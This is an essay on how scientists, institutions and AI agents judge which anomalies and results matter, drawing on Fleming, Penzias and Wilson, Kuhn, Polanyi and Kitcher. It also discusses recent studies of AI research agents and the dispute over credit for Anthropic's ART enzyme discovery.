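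Fleming noticed the clear patch, probably because a few years earlier he had discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria. He grew the mould again, streaked different bacteria up to it, and found that some did not grow near it.

A pipeline that had kept the dish could still have dismissed a sound result as an error if it ran only the obvious check, which is to grow staphylococcus and then add mould. This usually doesn't work, because penicillin stops bacteria from building new cell walls and so has little effect on colonies that have finished growing. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, concluded decades later that the mould must have grown first, during a cool spell, and the bacteria afterwards.

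Fleming saw only part of penicillin's importance. His 1929 paper suggested that it might be useful as an antiseptic, but the paper's title highlighted a laboratory technique, using penicillin to clear away other bacteria so that the bacillus supposed to cause influenza could grow. He couldn't purify penicillin, and mostly worked on other things. In May 1940 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

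### The antenna noise

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson spent much of a year trying to eliminate the radio noise that turned out to be their discovery. In 1964 they were preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Labs in New Jersey for radio astronomy. When they pointed it straight up, it picked up noise equivalent to a temperature of 6.7 degrees above absolute zero. They could attribute 2.3 degrees to the atmosphere, 0.8 to losses in the antenna and at most 0.1 to the ground, which left 3.5 degrees unexplained, give or take 1. The excess was the same in every direction and every season. They ruled out New York City as the source, taped over the antenna's riveted joints, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings, but the noise barely changed.

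Calibration software is designed to remove signals like this one. A pipeline that estimated a constant offset and subtracted it from every reading would have produced good maps of radio sources but erased the evidence for the discovery. Edward Ohm, an engineer who was also at Bell Labs, had done something similar by hand in 1961. He measured about 3 degrees more than he expected from the same antenna, but his margin of error was about as large, so he had no reason to think he had found anything. Penzias and Wilson compared their antenna with a reference source cooled with liquid helium, so they knew their errors well enough for the excess to surprise them.

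Penzias and Wilson still didn't know what the noise was. Penzias happened to mention it to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard that Robert Dicke's group at Princeton was preparing to look for heat left over from a hot early universe. The two groups published companion letters in 1965, and Penzias and Wilson left the explanation to the Princeton group.

An AI system might have done better than either group at this last step. In 1948, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted leftover radiation at about 5 kelvin, but neither group knew of the prediction. If nobody had already subtracted the glow from the data, a language model searching the literature for a faint, uniform glow of a few kelvin could plausibly have found the prediction in an afternoon.

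### When an oddity is worth checking

Throwing away oddities is usually sensible. Suppose that one odd dish in 1,000 shows a real effect. A check detects real effects 90 per cent of the time and wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest. After an odd dish passes one check, the probability that the effect is real is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8 per cent.

If a dish also passes a second, independent check, the chance that its effect is real rises to 89 per cent. Checking 1,000 dishes once and rechecking the 11 or so that pass takes about 1,011 checks and finds 0.81 real effects on average. The policy is worthwhile only if a real effect is worth more than about 1,250 checks.

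So a researcher has to guess how important a result would be, before knowing whether it is real, to decide whether to test its soundness. The guess matters less when checks take few resources. The pipeline that would have thrown out Fleming's dish could, with different instructions, test every unusual dish in the building.

### Kuhn on anomalies

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. He calls this normal science. An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations the paradigm has created, so only someone who knows in detail what ought to happen can notice one.

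Even then, people are slow. Kuhn describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people identified the card as an ordinary one and noticed nothing odd. At longer exposures they grew uneasy, and a few never worked out what was wrong.

Most anomalies don't overturn a paradigm. Scientists explain them within it or put them aside, and they abandon the paradigm only when they have another to move to. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked on two similar anomalies. Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, so he proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of where he had predicted. Mercury was also straying, by around 40 arcseconds a century, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan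 doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915. Le Verrier could not have told from the measurements which anomaly was caused by an unseen planet and which by a fault in the theory.

On Kuhn's account, a system that predicts well within a framework should be good at noticing anomalies, because its predictions are precise. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that such a system may still be unable to replace the framework. Developers train most machine-learning systems to minimise prediction error on data whose categories people fixed in advance. In the nineteenth century William Farr, who believed that foul air caused disease, found that cholera deaths in London were highest on low ground. Low ground was also near the polluted Thames, but Farr had organised his data around air. A model trained on his records might have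 predicted deaths very well without ever pointing to water as the cause.

The essay's physics example is more troublesome. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein did without the ether. At first both theories fitted the known data about equally well, so a system that judged them only by fit would have had no reason to choose Einstein's. The advantage of Einstein's theory was what it led to later, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Asimov Press warns that science could become "hypernormal", with ever better predictions and fewer new kinds of question.

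Farr's records were less of a trap than the essay suggests. The physician John Snow took the death records that Farr's office compiled and found out which company supplied each house with water. During the 1854 epidemic there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by one company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by another, which drew its water from further up the river. Farr eventually accepted that water was to blame. An agent that can search for other data can add a column to a table, as Snow did, but a model that can only fit the table it is given can't. The argument is therefore much stronger against programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from fixed databases, than against research agents.

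One could also reply that human scientists hardly ever replace frameworks either. Lord Kelvin was certain that the ether existed, and Albert Michelson kept believing in it after his own experiment failed to detect it. If scientific judgement meant the ability to replace a paradigm, nearly every working scientist would lack it. Kuhn also thought science was better off with most people doing normal science.

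This is a fair answer to anyone who says that AI systems can't do real research because they stay within a framework, but it is less reassuring if AI systems come to do most of the research. It took only one person to drop the ether, and Einstein, then a patent clerk in Bern, came from a large and varied population. Ten thousand copies of one model would lack that variety, and Bisht and colleagues found that even models from different companies propose much the same hypotheses.

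### Papers that wait decades

Whole fields can also be slow to recognise that a result matters. Information scientists call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost uncited for years and then attracts many citations. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched for such papers among more than 22 million. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum is the paper's score. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one with no citations for fifty years and 100 in the next scores 2,450.

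They found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, only a continuous range of delays in recognition. The extreme cases included Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, which introduced what is now called principal component analysis, and the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. The delayed attention often came from another field.

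Delays in recognition seem to affect unusual work most. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited after fifteen years, but had no such advantage in the first three.

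A delay in recognising a paper is not always an error of judgement, because a paper can become important when the world changes. Pearson's method is most useful on large tables of data, and nobody in 1901 had computers to handle them. Even a perfect judge at the time might have ranked his paper low.

### Learning importance from citations

Such delays are a problem for any model that learns importance from citations, as Scientific Judge does. Its developers formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations than the other. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

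In the tests, the developers showed it every pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent, not 50. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* gives these results for a version with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
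| Papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Accuracy was no lower on later papers, but only part of the gain transferred to other fields. Training on computer science alone improved accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when the training included physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without any of this training, so a general model had already learned most of the ability from ordinary text.

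Some of this reasonably counts as recognising importance. Researchers cite work they use, which is close to what Weinberg meant by scientific merit. A scientist who calls a new result important is often predicting what colleagues will do with it, and the model makes that prediction from an abstract, before any citations are available.

But a paper from 2025 has had very little time to collect citations, so that test measures early reception, and Wang and colleagues found that novel work has no advantage at that stage. The model also predicts online attention slightly better than it predicts citations, and few people would call a forecast of online attention a judgement of importance. Its input is also limited to how a discovery is presented, which can leave out why the discovery matters. Penzias and Wilson, for example, reported their detection of the cosmic microwave background in a letter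 titled *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*.

Citations aren't a reliable sign of soundness. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy examined papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that reported experiments other researchers had tried to repeat. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than the ones that succeeded. A model trained on citations could learn to rank exciting but false results above sound ones.

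Scientific Judge has therefore learned to forecast how a field will receive a paper. For most papers that is probably a decent guide to their importance, and it might help an editor with a thousand submissions. The forecast is least reliable for papers that a field is slow to appreciate, which include some of the most valuable. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* lists delayed impact as a limitation and suggests modelling how citations develop over time. To test whether a model could do this, researchers would want one trained only on text from before, say, 1985, because the training data of today's language models includes the later history of those papers. They would then ask it which neglected papers would eventually gain recognition.

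### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Agents that do their own research also have to judge their own results, usually without a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

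They used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credit for GPU experiments for each question.

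The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly in judging whether results were sound, especially negative ones. Each agent first tried its most ambitious idea on a small artificial or hand-picked dataset, saw no effect, and dropped the idea. If a test would detect a real effect only 30 per cent of the time, a null result is hardly evidence that the effect is absent. The agent on the second question discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no method of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the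 paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents also misjudged how much their results mattered. David Africa, a reviewer of the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and duller as it discarded each one. The agents ended up with thorough accounts of negative findings that few researchers would want to read.

The agents received criticism that could have saved them. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and these raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. But the serious objections came in a long list with trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and extra checks instead of starting again, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

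Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But their experiment can't show that these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work, and they had their own answers to defend. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. Several members of the team acknowledge that they had been publicly sceptical about AI systems soon automating AI research. A second run on the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same faults, although that agent found some realistic data and overspent early instead of underspending. Stronger models have come out since. The study is good evidence for the capability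 claim as it stood in the summer of 2026, on questions that, unlike TasteVal's, had no score.

### The enzyme that Claude noticed

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new biology laboratory had made its first discovery, an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and reduced some 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

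One agent, reading raw DNA, found a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to an enzyme gene and a second gene. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, points out that ordinary software for searching genomes sorts sequences by features someone has listed in advance. It therefore misses any oddity that isn't on the list. Human experts notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences. An agent that reads the DNA itself can, in principle, notice them at that scale. The same point applies to Fleming's dish, although Claude was looking for something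 unusual, as instructed, whereas Fleming was only tidying up.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes, and worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,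 and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

Parts of the system were already in print. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that described one such enzyme, in a virus called MarsHill, and the non-coding DNA beside it. The credit divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Who took it |
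|---|---|
| Chose to search for unusual reverse transcriptases | Anthropic's scientists |
| First described the enzyme and the DNA beside it | The 2021 article |
| First linked the enzymes to a set of RNAs | Mestre's group, by its own account |
| Chose 20 leads out of about 3,500 | Claude |
| Noticed the repeats and their likeness to CRISPR | Claude, and possibly Mestre's group before it |
| Carried out the laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |
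| Found out what the system does | Nobody so far |

If Mestre's account of the dates is right, his group found at least part of the system first, whether or not Claude was trained on any of his drafts. The training matters more for judging what Claude can do. If none of the drafts reached the model, it noticed in a day something that a specialist had thought worth years of work, which is impressive. If any did, the episode is hardly evidence that Claude can recognise an important result.

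Mestre has shown that Anthropic had an opportunity to use his drafts, but not that it did. His group and Claude analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, so they could easily have reached the same result independently. Yoon and colleagues say that Claude's transcripts show it picking out the repeats from the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is evidence that Claude saw the repeats, but something in its training could still have made it readier to find them interesting. Outsiders could get closer to an answer by giving the same instruction to another company's model whose training ended before the announcement.

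Some biologists had a different complaint. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post in which one of them wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that Anthropic released more favourable remarks from Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

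The history of CRISPR supports the complaint. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats in 1987 and wrote that they didn't know what the repeats were for. Biologists took about twenty years to show that the repeats belonged to an immune system, and nobody showed how to program that system to cut chosen DNA until 2012. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) cites CRISPR as a discovery that began with someone noticing something odd, but a great many investigations that came to nothing began that way too. ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987. Early experiments suggest that its repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but nobody knows whether the enzyme uses them, or what the virus gains from having them.

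## Organisational judgement over effort, money and trust

Researchers took twenty-five years to turn the odd CRISPR repeats reported in 1987 into a tool for cutting DNA, and someone had to fund the work throughout. ART could prove as useful as CRISPR, or it could do very little, and Anthropic has to decide how many of its biologists should spend their time finding out.

Decisions like this call for organisational judgement, which includes:

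- setting an agenda, such as whether to study ART or another of the twenty leads that Claude picked out;
- spreading effort over rival approaches, since biologists may have several ideas about what the repeats do;
- protecting slow projects from people who want results sooner;
- ending projects that have failed;
- deciding whose results to rely on without repeating the work.

A good decision can look wasteful for years. Max Perutz began to study the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, at Cambridge in 1937. He didn't find a working method until 1953, and he had only a rough structure by 1959. Lawrence Bragg, who ran the laboratory from 1938, got him money from the Rockefeller Foundation and later from the Medical Research Council. A manager who ended every project that had no result after ten years would have ended this one, but would also have ended many projects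 that deserved to be ended.

### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's republic

Perutz had come to Cambridge to work under J. D. Bernal, a pioneer of X-ray crystallography and a Communist. Bernal thought society left far too much of this judgement to individual professors. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), he argued that British science had too little money and wasted much of what it had. Scientists repeated one another's work without knowing it, papers didn't reach the people who could have used them, and governments and companies put weapons and profits ahead of health and food. Bernal wanted a much larger budget, better ways of distributing papers, and plans for whole fields of research. He accepted that nobody can plan a discovery, so scientists would have to revise the plans as results came in.

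Polanyi campaigned against this programme for more than twenty years. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) is the fullest statement of his alternative. In it he attacks the British movement for planning science, though he doesn't name Bernal. He asks the reader to imagine several helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they share out the pieces and work separately, hardly any of each helper's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a full copy of the puzzle, the group will do little better than its best member. But if they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, each can respond as soon as somebody else fits a piece. A director would only slow them down, because the group could then do only what one person could think of.

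Polanyi thought scientists adjust to one another's published results much as buyers and sellers adjust to prices. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping areas of competence connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. He called their combined verdict "scientific opinion" and argued that it should control appointments, journals and grants, and move money from fields producing little to fields producing more.

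Polanyi's main evidence comes from Britain in 1945. Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, wrote to the Royal Society on behalf of the committee that funded universities, asking for help identifying neglected subjects. The society's committees drew up lists. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and thought its list vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, but these had almost no effect. Polanyi concluded that the country's best scientists had shown a central authority can't do much better than scientists do spontaneously.

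One failed scheme is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The committees could only advise, several of their chairmen already doubted the idea, and Polanyi had opposed it from the start.

Polanyi also recalls a BBC broadcast of January 1945 in which he and Bertrand Russell were asked what practical use relativity might have, and neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi takes this as proof that nobody can steer research towards useful results. But he and Russell had no answer partly because the Manhattan Project was secret. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had used Einstein's equation to calculate the energy of fission six years before the broadcast. Einstein could not have foreseen any of this in 1905, so the example is evidence against planning research forty years ahead, but not against planning it five years ahead.

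The two men were also partly talking about different things. Polanyi set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, where somebody has already decided what the results are for. Planning has its best record there, as the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project show. Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His argument is much more convincing for research whose target nobody can state in advance, and there he was probably not far wrong.

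### What an AI company resembles

A company that runs thousands of agents is closer to Bernal's plan than to Polanyi's republic. Its managers own the computers, set the priorities and decide how much machine time each project gets. Unlike a scientist, who can take an idea their professor dislikes to another university, an agent can't take its idea to another company.

The plan serves a different purpose, though, because Bernal wanted planners to put public welfare ahead of profit and a company has to earn a return for its investors. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but argues for a more moderate version of his main conclusions.

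Below the level of management, agents can still coordinate as Polanyi's jigsaw helpers do, provided they all see each result as it arrives. Polanyi distrusted central direction largely because no one person can know much of science. This reason is weaker than it was in 1962, because a language model has learned something about every field. But it still partly holds, because the next step may depend on results that are an hour old and scattered through the working notes of thousands of agents, and no single agent can keep track of them all.

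Rival companies are most like the helpers who each have a separate copy of the puzzle. They keep many of their best results secret, so others have to solve the same problems again. Bernal would have recognised this duplication and Polanyi the secrecy that causes it. The companies aren't completely cut off from one another, though, because they publish some of their work and researchers change jobs.

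### How to divide ten workers

Polanyi assumed that scientists who can see one another's results will spread themselves sensibly over the available problems. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this assumption in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) by comparing the division of workers that would be best for a community with the one its members would choose for themselves.

Suppose that ten workers want to solve a problem and have two approaches, A and B. Exactly one of them is sound. The probability that it is A is 0.6, and the probability that it is B is 0.4. If *n* workers follow the sound approach, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With *a* workers on A and *b* on B, the overall chance of success is

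0.6 × (1 − 0.8ᵃ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8ᵇ).

| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% |
| 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 36% |

The best division puts four people on B, the approach that is probably wrong, because each extra worker on an approach adds less than the one before. When nine people are already working on A, a tenth raises the chance of success by 1.6 percentage points, but the same person working alone on B would raise it by 8 points.

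Ten people who each wanted to back the approach more likely to succeed would all choose A, and would fail nearly half the time. More surprisingly, Kitcher concluded that less noble motives can lead to a better division. Suppose the workers care only about a prize, which goes to a random member of the team that succeeds. With seven on A and three on B, each worker on A has a 6.8 per cent chance of the prize and each worker on B has a 6.5 per cent chance. Anyone who switched would do worse, because the new team would be more crowded. So the group would have a 67 per cent chance of solving the problem, one percentage point below the best possible.

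Copies of one model resemble the ten people who all back the likelier approach. Given the same evidence, they tend to make the same estimate and choose A, so adding more copies hardly helps. A thousand agents on A can't succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, because A is unsound in the other 40 per cent of cases. If five hundred worked on each approach, success would be almost certain.

In this example, a manager could simply assign four of ten agents to B, or each agent could choose at random, picking A with probability 0.6. Random choice gives a 66 per cent chance of success on average. Agents therefore don't need different opinions to divide their work well, but at least one of them has to think of B. Using different models doesn't guarantee this, because they can converge on the same first experiment, as they did for one of the papers that Kanke gave them.

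The formula also assumes that people working on the same approach have independent chances of success. Ten agents that made identical attempts would do no better than one, so ten on A would succeed only 12 per cent of the time. Real agents vary more than that, because their outputs are partly random and each sees different results, but probably less than ten scientists would.

Variety isn't always best, either. If the probability that A is sound were above about 88 per cent, it would be best to put all ten workers on it. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence for A is that strong, because Kitcher's model takes those probabilities as given.

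### What patient funding did

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They awarded the grant but advised him to drop that project. Capecchi instead put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the result.

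*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story and then tests whether the terms of a grant affect how often such gambles happen. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers seldom forgive failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, pays for a person instead. It typically appoints investigators for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them change direction. For review, they submit only their five best papers, although they publish 29 on average in the first five years.

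Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on other grants, mainly from the NIH. Because the HHMI scientists already had stronger records, the team gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled them, left out 49 people who had no good match, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

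Appointment by HHMI was associated with 39 per cent more papers, 55 per cent more papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of all papers, and 97 per cent more in the most-cited 1 per cent. The HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and failed more, publishing 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

The HHMI group had more failures, whereas one would expect fewer if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well. The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so an assessor who compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have found no benefit from patience.

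HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its juries may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. It also gave them generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH funding. The study is fairly good evidence that money, freedom and patience together lead to more highly cited work, but much weaker evidence that patience alone does.

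HHMI ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remaining ones at the second, where recent achievements counted for much more. It seems sensible to make the first review more lenient, because that is when a difficult project is least likely to have anything to show.

Drug companies have often had trouble ending projects. When managers count how many candidate drugs move forward, scientists have a reason to keep working on weak ones. AstraZeneca changed its rules in 2011 to reward staff for finding out early whether a drug would work. In 2018 it reported that the share of its candidates that got through final-stage trials had risen from 4 to 19 per cent. Other things changed at the company in those years, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase.

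Current AI agents seem to make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent dropped six approaches in less than a day. It had no career to risk by persisting, but it also had nobody like Bragg to tell it to carry on.

### Whose results to rely on

People often drop an approach because they trust somebody else's negative result. In 1954 the American physician E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then stopped considering bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers. But Palmer's stain had not shown the bacteria clearly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found them in the early 1980s and eventually convinced other doctors that the bacteria cause most ulcers.

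If a test misses a real effect 30 per cent of the time and everyone relies on one laboratory, a sound approach has a 30 per cent chance of being abandoned. If three laboratories test it independently and one positive result is enough to continue, the chance falls to 2.7 per cent. But three laboratories that all used Palmer's stain would have been little better than one, because their errors would not have been independent.

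The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used the ulcer case to argue that scientists can share results too freely. In his simulations, groups in which everyone saw every result agreed sooner but were wrong more often than groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that this happens only when the problem is hard, for instance when one option is only slightly better than the other. Limiting communication therefore isn't a good general rule, but it might still suit agents, which can all read the same negative result within seconds and draw the same wrong inference from it.

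Deciding what to ignore is part of the same judgement. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that a single hydrogen atom striking a metal wire could give it up to a hundred electronvolts of energy. According to Polanyi, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of fission if true. The physicists he asked couldn't find a mistake in the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and they turned out to have missed nothing. They were relying on what their field already believed, as were the doctors who wrongly ignored bacteria. Neither group could have known whether it was right without doing more work.

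### Agents that run their own research

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to Kanke's summary, found no sign that any of them let agents decide its research agenda or budget. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts from September suggest the same, though METR's assessment predates the strongest models of late 2026.

Agents can also influence an agenda without formally setting it. Anthropic's scientists made the final choice from Claude's shortlist of 20 systems, but Claude had in effect already ruled out about 3,480 others.

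The most direct test of agents that set their own agendas is Station, an environment where a small community of them does research together. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran it with three agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every agent took one turn in each of 300 rounds. On its turn, an agent could order an experiment from a coding assistant, write to the others or submit a paper to a shared archive, where another AI system reviewed it. Each new agent worked alone for its first 20 rounds before it could read the others' findings.

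This is close to a miniature republic of science, but Du and Chung added two rules that Polanyi's version lacks. First, one agent becomes the Supervisor, which may not suggest topics. Once another agent has chosen a direction, the Supervisor holds it to that choice for at least 60 rounds and rejects nearly every request to change. Second, every 50 rounds, each agent must review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews for all the agents, because Du and Chung had found it more rigorous and neutral about the value of research.

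Du and Chung tested Station on the main questions of three papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had no access to the web or to the papers' findings. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 checked how many of those parts the agents' final report stated and supported with evidence. In a sample of 66 judgements, GPT-5.5 agreed with a human expert on 64. Du and Chung also gave the questions to OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and to AI Scientist-v2, two systems in which a central controller directs the work. These systems had, on average, at least as much time for experiments as Station, and Du and Chung ran AI Scientist-v2 with three different models.

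| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing program form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do certain networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The systems also differed in their procedures and models. For example, only Station combined models from three companies, which may have given it some of the variety that copies of one model lack. Du and Chung therefore expressly don't attribute the gain to decentralisation, and the result isn't clear support for Polanyi over Bernal.

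The models' training data may also have helped, since the paper on planning came out in April 2025, before some of the models finished training. Chung co-wrote that paper, so he knew the subject very well when he designed the test. But the rival systems ran on the same models and recovered very little, so earlier exposure to the paper can't be the whole explanation.

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the self-reviews, the score on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the average time an agent stayed with a project fell from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. Agents without the two rules kept looking for signs of plans inside the program, but less often tested whether altering those signs changed what the program did. Each version was run only three times, and because the two rules were removed together, nobody knows which mattered more. Even without them, Station scored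 three times as high as the best rival, so most of its advantage came from something else.

The Supervisor's rule is nearly the opposite of HHMI's policy, which lets scientists abandon a project whenever they like, yet both may be reasonable. Capecchi had a good idea and needed protection from reviewers who wanted him to drop it, whereas an agent mostly needs protection from its own tendency to give up. But the rule also keeps agents on approaches that really have failed, and Du and Chung don't report how often that happened.

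Running Station for longer didn't help much, either. It had recovered 61.2 per cent of the findings after 100 rounds, and the other 200 rounds added only 1.5 points. The findings the agents missed tended to be the deeper explanations. For instance, they found signs of planning inside the game-playing program, but didn't discover that it plans both forwards from the boxes it has to push and backwards from the places where they must end up. On the question about time, the original paper had asked how the networks' memory works, but the agents often worked on improving that memory, which gave them a score to follow.

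The agents' agendas had weaknesses too. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details. That is one person's opinion, and the researchers in TASTE often disagreed about proposals. But reviewers made the same complaint about the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which used different software and asked different questions.

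Station also left out much of what a research director does. Every agent got a turn in every round, whatever it had achieved, so no agent had to decide whether another project deserved more money or none.

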